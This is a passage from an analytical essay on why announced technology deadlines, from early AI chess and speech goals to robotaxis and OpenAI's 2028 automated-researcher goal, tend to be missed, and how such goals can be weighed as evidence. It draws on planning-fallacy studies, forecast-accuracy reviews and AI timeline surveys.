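Half of these technologies had not reached routine use by December 2026. For the others, the time from demonstration to routine use depends heavily on which demonstration is counted. Obeying traffic laws in a mock city, as cars did in 2007, was much closer to a taxi's job than following a motorway, so less work remained afterwards.

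The 1987 date comes from Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a 2026 essay arguing that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, while hardware takes longer. One of his examples is Linux, a free operating system that appeared in 1991 but that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. His *Deployment at scale takes decades* uses his own research from about 40 years earlier, which took thirty years to start becoming practical. Brooks is an experienced roboticist, but these are estimates based on examples he chose himself, so they carry less weight than a systematic count would.

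The end date is also uncertain. Brooks describes three groups who help Waymo's cars: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give the cars instructions, and casual workers who do jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. If routine use means operating without their help, robotaxis had not reached it by 2026.

OpenAI's intern goal does not fit this pattern. Much of the company's evidence was its researchers' daily use of coding agents, so people were already using the technology when OpenAI declared success. The gap could disappear because the company that built the software was also its first user, and nobody had to install machinery or get permission to use a public road.

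### The planning fallacy

Psychologists have tested one explanation for early dates, the planning fallacy, quite thoroughly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea in 1979, and *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five experiments on it with university students.

| Experiment | Who predicted, and what | Days predicted | Days taken | Ratio | Finished by the predicted date |
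|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students, their own theses | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
| 2 | Students, their own coursework | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| 2 | Students, their own other tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 3 | Students, their own coursework, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 4 | Students, their own computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 4 | The same, after linking it to past work | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 60% |
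| 5 | Other people, the same exercise | 8.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 68% |

The students in the first experiment also estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished even by then. Four students had still not handed in a thesis two semesters later, and the averages exclude them, so the true average delay was longer.

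In the third experiment, 71 per cent of the students' thoughts were about their plans for the project and only 1 per cent were about past problems. The fourth experiment was designed to shift students' attention to the past, but simply recalling earlier assignments barely reduced their optimism. The optimism disappeared only when students worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and then described how that might happen. Even then, their typical error stayed at about two days, because some of them now predicted dates that were too late.

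The second experiment is the most relevant to dated goals, because 62 of its students had deadlines set by somebody else. About 81 per cent of them met the deadline, but only 39 per cent finished by the earlier date they had predicted. People expect to finish long before a deadline, but they hurry when it is close.

If this explains the goals in the table, the people doing the work should be too optimistic, and dates imposed from outside should hold better than their own estimates. Reddy's 1976 forecast of a cheap speech system fits, and so do DARPA's 1986 road run and the Tokyo exam, with ratios between 1.3 and 2. The automated highway met a date imposed by Congress, but the armed forces missed the dates Congress imposed for unmanned aircraft and combat vehicles.

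Committees may be more prone to setting deadlines that are too short. The magazine The Psychologist reported a 2005 experiment by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which people who estimated a task's length together thought more about their own skill and their team-mates' ability than people who estimated alone. Newell's speech committee, however, rejected a three-year plan as too short.

The planning fallacy is a less convincing explanation for delays of four times the promised length. The students misjudged how long a thesis would take but knew how to write one, whereas Simon and Newell did not know how to build a chess champion. The method Simon and Newell had in mind was not the one that eventually worked.

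### Competition for money

Buehler and colleagues noted that supporters of large construction projects may deliberately give over-optimistic costs and dates to win approval, which researchers who study such projects call strategic misrepresentation. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that bias comes mainly from errors of thinking in small projects and mainly from politics in big ones. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly argues that honest optimism explains more where political pressure is low, and deliberate distortion explains more where it is high.

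Competition can produce deadlines that are too early even if every applicant is honest. Suppose five laboratories estimate that a machine will take 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years to build, and the true answer is 10. The estimates are right on average, but a funder who wants quick results will choose the laboratory that estimated 6 years. The public goal will then have a delay ratio of 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7.

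Some evidence suggests that funders reward confident language. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, 2024) analysed 13,520 applications to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation and 3,210 to two American government agencies. They counted promotional words such as "unique" and "revolutionary", and allowed for the applicants' publications and earlier grants. At the foundation, the estimated chance of success rose from 11 per cent for applications with the fewest such words to 21 per cent for those with the most.

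This is a correlation. Applications with more promotional words also tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways, so some of the praise may have been deserved. But unusual combinations by themselves were not associated with a better chance of funding, which weakens that explanation. The study did not look at dates, so it supports only the first half of the argument, that bold promises attract money.

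The demand for money may explain Georgetown's translation forecast, which helped to win a grant, and OpenAI's goals, which it announced during a corporate restructuring. It may also explain the car makers' promises. According to Brooks, who draws on a history by Peter Norton, General Motors promised at the 1939 World's Fair that autonomous vehicles would arrive by 1960. The company repeated the promise in 1964. If the Phoenix taxis fulfilled it, they did so after 81 years instead of 21, a delay ratio of 3.9. ARPA's speech programme is the main exception, because several members of Newell's committee were going to receive the money but still set a cautious target.

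### Dates that were meant to motivate

Simon defended the 1957 predictions as a way to galvanise the field, and RoboCup's founders called 2050 an audacious challenge. In the clearest case of a setter deliberately making a goal harder, Kelly raised the experts' figures for DARPA's vehicle by about a fifth to put pressure on the researchers. If a date is set early to motivate people, missing it is no surprise, and the goal is better judged by whether they achieve more than they would have with an easier one.

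Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, did experiments with a computer game in which players ran an airline for ten simulated years. The first experiment used 39 teams of managers, and the second used 59 students. Some players got a moderate profit target, which was $60 million for the managers. Others got a "stretch" target of $315 million, which only the best tenth of players had reached in trials.

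Only 19 per cent of the manager teams and 13 per cent of the students met or nearly met the stretch target. Neither the average nor the median profit was significantly higher than with the moderate target, but the results varied much more. A few players did extremely well, and some went bankrupt. Many others privately set themselves lower targets. By the last round, the students' own targets, which Gary and colleagues inferred from a questionnaire and earlier results, were 47 per cent below the stretch target.

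The Humanoid League and ICOT lowered their aims in much the same way as the players did. The comparison is loose, though, because the players had a profit target instead of a date and their game was short. Gary and colleagues also accept that difficult goals improve performance on well-structured tasks. ARPA's speech specification was closer to that kind of task than RoboCup's 2050 match, which has no agreed limits on the robots' size, speed or strength.

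Research on prizes gives better evidence that a public target changes what people do. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's farm machinery competitions, which drew 15,032 entries between 1839 and 1939. The society announced a year ahead which kinds of machine could win. Prizes attracted more entrants and were associated with more patents for the kinds of machine concerned.

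The society might have chosen fields that were already improving. Brunt and colleagues addressed this by looking at 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. The effects of cash prizes and the gold medal were even larger in those years, perhaps because inventors had more notice. The inventors also didn't seem to be just switching from other kinds of machine. Medals had a bigger effect than cash prizes, which on average covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine.

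Evidence about modern prizes is weaker. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, reports that teams spent more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. It also acknowledges a lack of robust evidence that prizes work. *Innovation inducement prizes* identifies the basic difficulty as estimating what would have happened without the prize. The same difficulty applies to every goal in the table. For example, nobody knows when a computer would have beaten the chess champion if Simon and Newell had not made their prediction.

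The prize research fits DARPA's desert races, which attracted many new teams. It explains why people put in more effort but does not show how many years a deadline saves.

### Goals that other people reached by another method

Several organisations gave up on a goal that someone else later reached in a different way:

| Goal | Who gave up, and when | What worked | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the Tokyo exam | NII, 2016 | A general language model | 2025 |
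| Drive fast on a road | DARPA, 1988 | Tracking a few road features, and later a neural network | 1989 to 1991 |
| Take dictation | ICOT, by 1992 | Statistical models trained on recorded speech | Late 1990s |
| Translate everyday language | American funders, after 1966 | Systems that learn from translated text | 2021 at the latest |

For the exam, dictation and translation, the delay ratio mostly measures how long it took for a method that the original team was not using to emerge. Better planning by that team would not have changed the date much. If Brooks is right that a new idea needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, a ten-year goal that depends on a new idea will usually be met late, whatever the motives of the people who set it.

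This also helps explain some of the successes. ICOT knew how to build parallel machines, the highway engineers knew how to follow magnets, and Reddy could see chess programs improving as computers got faster. Harpy is a partial exception because it relied on a network design that appeared in 1974, three years after ARPA set the goal. ARPA was paying several teams to try different designs, which made one of them more likely to find something new in time.

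A few cases fit none of these explanations. Reddy's chess goal and the Humanoid League's target of eleven players were reached so early that over-optimism cannot explain them. The League's target was reached early largely because companies outside RoboCup started selling good robots. Members of Congress had no grant to win and were not going to build the combat vehicles for which they set a target. That target failed because it depended on a single Army programme, which the Defense Secretary cut back six years before the deadline.

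## Whether self-set goals are useful evidence about the future

OpenAI's goal is to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. For a government or rival company that wants to know when such a system will exist, there are serious arguments for ignoring that date, for adjusting it for the usual delay, and for trusting it more than any outside forecast.

The argument for ignoring a goal's date is that people choose dates for reasons unrelated to when they expect to succeed. Simon wanted to motivate a field, RoboCup's founders wanted a bold challenge, and Georgetown's linguists wanted a grant. If they would have announced the same date whether success was five or fifty years away, the date is not evidence of how close they were.

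The argument for adjusting a self-set deadline is that a consistent bias can be corrected. The planning fallacy makes most estimates too short, so an observer can calculate the typical ratio of actual to planned time for past goals and multiply new estimates by it.

The argument for trusting a company's self-set goal is that the company can influence the outcome. If it falls behind, it can hire people, buy chips or drop other projects. It also knows its own plans and unpublished results.

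If dates are only wishes, people should give similar ones whatever the state of the technology. If the dates are consistently biased, delay ratios should cluster. If control over the work matters, organisations that run it themselves should meet more of their goals.

### Human-level AI, about twenty years away

The best-known evidence that dates are only wishes comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The paper uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

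Of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient because it makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is too distant to be disproved during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, but rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

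Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but this rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used, with 62 entries, recorded how people had reached their dates, and "expert authority" was one of eight options. That option seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An expert who used a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

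Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers who were trying to build general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict a date 10 to 25 years away, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". They may be biased towards their own work, or people who expect general AI soon may be more likely to work on it.

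The clustering still holds, but in a weaker form, and it makes any one person's prediction of "twenty years" poor evidence. It does not prove that recent predictions are wrong. If human-level AI arrived in 2040, everyone who said "twenty years" in 1970 or 1990 would have been wrong, and anyone who said it in 2020 would have been right. The database also contains mostly predictions that people chose to publish, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish. Most researchers in the 1973 survey expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years.

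### Dates that receded and then came closer

Repeated surveys avoid some of this selection, because the organisers choose the questions. Every six years since 1997, Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield has asked people at a speech recognition workshop when certain statements will come true. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, reported five rounds of results. The median answers included:

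| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Most automated phone lines accept speech | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Booking flights by voice is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Machines match the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
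| A caller talks to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| All twelve original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |

Between 1997 and 2009 the overall median moved 18 years later, so it was six years further away in 2009 than it had been in 1997. Over the next 12 years it moved by only two years. The share of "never" answers rose from 17 to 28 per cent by 2009 and fell to 2 per cent by 2021, although only 21 people took part in the 2021 round.

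The respondents were too optimistic about products. If the 2021 answers are right about when dictation became standard on new PCs, the delay ratio for the 1997 forecast is (2020 − 1997) ÷ (2000 − 1997) = 7.7. For automated phone lines it is 4.8. Specialists made these forecasts without setting deadlines to motivate anyone, and the forecasts were at least as late as Simon and Newell's goals. But the expected date for a machine that could pass as a person on the phone moved twenty years earlier.

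The predicted date for booking flights by voice receded for another reason. In an earlier paper with the same title, Moore and Marxer (2016) reported that respondents considered websites a better way to book. By 2015, 41 per cent thought that booking by voice would never become the norm. A predicted date can therefore be wrong because people no longer want the technology, even if it works.

The answers also clustered on round years, with a peak at 2050 in each of the first four surveys. RoboCup's founders had chosen about the same date.

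The 1997 results were so negative that people at the workshop worried about the effect on funding agencies and agreed not to publish them. They came out in 2005, along with the 2003 results, so for eight years outsiders could read the field's public promises without seeing this record of its doubts.

### Hit rates for long-range forecasts

Several studies have checked large sets of old technology forecasts. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's judgments on 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares forecasts made by different methods and over different periods. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) does the same for forecasts of ten years or more, including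 ones about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checks 81 statements about the year 2020 from reports, articles and a novel of the 1990s.

| Study | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | Event came within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
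| Mullins | The same | 33–36% at every horizon |
| Kott and Perconti | A tested system existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |

Under the 30 per cent rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 is correct if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti used a much easier test. A technology counted if any advanced country had a tested system, sold one or used one experimentally. Ten experts, all Army employees, did the scoring and finished by 2018, two years before the forecasts were due. Nine of them scored the forecast that an unmanned ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and seven gave it full marks, yet the US Army cancelled its own programme for such a vehicle in 2025.

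The low accuracy that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts may depend on the documents they chose, since a separate study by Mullins, who also worked on theirs, found no decline beyond ten years. The difference between fields is more consistent across studies. Albright's panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, and 50 per cent or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. Goals show the same split, as ICOT's processors were on time and the Humanoid League's larger fields were late.

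Accuracy also varied with the forecasting method. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended a numerical trend were correct 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for expert judgement. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study, which weakens the comparison, but Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that models do better than expert judgement.

Under the 30 per cent rule, about nine of the 31 goals whose deadlines have passed fall inside the window, or 29 per cent, compared with 37 per cent of Mullins's technology forecasts. The direction of the errors differs more. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecast events came early about as often as late, whereas on the narrow reading 20 of the 31 goals were late and only four were early. The forecasting studies make forecasters look slightly better than they are, because an event that has not happened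 yet has no date to compare.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why we can learn less from studies of past forecasts than their percentages suggest. Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities and were often vague, such as a 1964 prediction of "reliable" weather forecasts. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since few people planned to check. Nobody can tell whether 76 per cent accuracy is impressive without knowing how well a simple guess would have done.

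### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, or standard tests. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reviewed the first results. On MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 per cent. They had not expected scores above 50 per cent until 2025, so AI reached that level in one year instead of four, a delay ratio of about 0.25.

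Steinhardt had also hired a separate group with a good record, which put the chance that AI would still score below 50.3 per cent on MATH in 2026 at about three in four. Progress was also faster than expected on a broad exam called MMLU and on video recognition, but slower on making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering. The MATH result appeared on the last possible day, so a one-day delay would have made the forecasters look much better.

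Steinhardt had been even more pessimistic about MATH than the forecasters in 2021, but learned from the error. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the actual scores fell near the middle of the ranges Steinhardt had predicted. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters again underestimated progress on benchmarks in another tournament, run by the forecasting site Metaculus with cash prizes.

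By 2025 the errors were smaller and went both ways. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the median answers of 421 people to a survey about the end of that year:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
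| Using a computer's desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because their starting figure was out of date.

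Longer-range forecasts of AI remain cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

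Both dates are 21 to 24 years away, inside Armstrong and Sotala's popular range. But they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. If we include the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply even odds of AGI by about 2057. The experts also gave a range, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, which is more useful than a single year.

The panel's short-term forecasts soon began to look too low. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could do so on tasks of 3.1 hours. The median expert did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. If this measure doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR later reported for its main measure, it would go from three hours to eight in about five months.

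Experts sometimes move their dates later, though. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* (2026), three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and two of the three moved theirs earlier in 2026.

### Multiplying by the usual delay

On the narrow reading, the median delay ratio for past goals is between 1.3 and 1.8. OpenAI had 29 months left when it announced its 2028 goal. Multiplying those 29 months by the median ratio would put completion between December 2028 and February 2030.

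Delays vary so much that it is hard to correct a new goal for them. The narrow ratios run from 0.3 to 4, which would put OpenAI's goal anywhere from July 2026, already past, to June 2035. A correction based on one case can also make a prediction worse. When Reddy set a thirty-year goal for a computer chess champion in 1988, Simon and Newell's ten-year prediction was 31 years old and still unmet, a ratio of at least 3.1. Applying that ratio to Reddy's goal would have put the champion no earlier than 2081, but Deep Blue won in 1997.

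The early benchmark forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so the same multiplier would have made them less accurate too. Unless the past cases closely resemble the new one, the multiplier is useful only as a reminder that a goal will probably be late.

### Whether control helps

In 14 of the 31 goals, the organisation that set the date also paid for and directed the work: the goals set by ARPA, DARPA, ICOT and NII, along with Google's self-driving cars and OpenAI's intern. On the narrow reading, someone met eight of these 14 on time, compared with three of the other 17. Congress is a borderline case because it provided money but left the work to others. If its three goals are counted in the first group, the figures become nine of 17 and two of 14, so the first group still has the better record.

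This is the best evidence for trusting some goals more than others, but an organisation that controls the work usually also controls how the goal is described, and can meet a modest version of it. On the broad reading, the successes fall to three of 14 against one of 17. Also, a German team outside DARPA's programme achieved one of the eight successes, the 1990 road speed.

Control also helps less when a goal needs a method that nobody has found yet, as the Tokyo exam did.

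### A worked estimate

A simple way to turn the record into a probability is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If people met k of n similar goals on time, the chance for the next one is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of meeting the next goal by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no past goals, the estimate is 1 ÷ 2, and after four successes in four attempts it is 5 ÷ 6. The rule assumes that the goals are alike and independent, and that every success rate was equally likely before any results were seen.

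On the narrow reading, the table has 11 successes among 31 goals, so the estimate is 12 ÷ 33 = 36 per cent. On the broad reading, with four successes, it is 5 ÷ 33 = 15 per cent. The answer changes with the choice of past goals:

| Past goals counted | Met, narrow | Estimate | Met, broad | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 in the table | 11 of 31 | 36% | 4 of 31 | 15% |
| Adding Brooks's 17 missed car dates | 11 of 48 | 24% | 4 of 48 | 10% |
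| Adding 31 forgotten failures | 11 of 62 | 19% | 4 of 62 | 8% |
| Adding 31 forgotten successes | 42 of 62 | 67% | 35 of 62 | 56% |
| Deadlines over five years | 6 of 23 | 28% | 2 of 23 | 12% |
| Deadlines within five years | 5 of 8 | 60% | 2 of 8 | 30% |
| The same, adding Brooks's dates | 5 of 25 | 22% | 2 of 25 | 11% |
| Within five years, with a number in the test | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

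Forgotten goals affect the estimate more than the formula does. Failed projects often disappear without an announcement, as ICOT's translation system did, which would make the table too optimistic. But routine successes disappear too, because histories rarely cover engineering targets that a team met on schedule. Adding nine forgotten successes and no forgotten failures would raise the narrow estimate from 36 to 50 per cent. Nobody knows the real mix of forgotten successes and failures. Even Mullins, who had a team of researchers, could not verify more than 40 per cent of the forecasts that had seemed possible to check.

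Choosing a narrower reference class makes the goals more alike but leaves fewer of them. The estimate of 67 per cent for short goals with numbers is based on only four cases, all from ARPA or DARPA, and three of them concern the same vehicle. Under the rule's assumptions, the true success rate has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 34 and 92 per cent. For all 31 goals, the equivalent range is roughly 23 to 50 per cent.

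OpenAI's 2028 goal has a short deadline and no number in its test. Four past goals fit that description: Georgetown's translation, Brin's cars, NII's "high" score and OpenAI's own intern. Two of them succeeded on the narrow reading and none on the broad one, which gives an estimated chance of success of 50 or 17 per cent. For RoboCup's 2050 goal, the long-deadline row gives 28 or 12 per cent. These figures are starting points for someone who knows nothing else about a goal. Evidence about the technology itself, such as how quickly AI is improving at research tasks, should raise or lower them.

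### What makes a goal informative

Knowing whether a small version of the method already works is the most useful help in judging a self-set deadline. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", which takes work and money, and insight, which takes a new idea. People can estimate grind fairly well, especially for projects they are not working on themselves. Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved. If a goal still needs an insight, its estimated date should have a very wide range in both directions.

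A deadline is also better evidence if the people who set it have funding for the whole period and would lose something by missing it. The Army's 2015 target depended on a programme that one Defense Secretary could cut. But a heavy penalty for failure can tempt an organisation to declare success early, so the test needs a fixed numerical threshold, and someone outside the organisation should measure the result.

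Intermediate steps make a distant goal informative long before its deadline. If a laboratory promises a machine in 2040 and a working part of it in 2028, observers will learn something in two years instead of fourteen. The people who set a goal can also give it a probability, as Newell's committee roughly did for ARPA's speech system. If an organisation does this for twenty goals, outsiders can check its probabilities against the results.

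Earlier versions of a target date are useful too, if they are still available. Suppose a company says in 2026 that its robot is five years away, and in 2029 that it is four years away. By the company's estimate, three years of work have brought the robot one year closer. If that pace continues, the remaining work will take twelve years instead of four, and the robot will arrive in 2041 instead of 2033.
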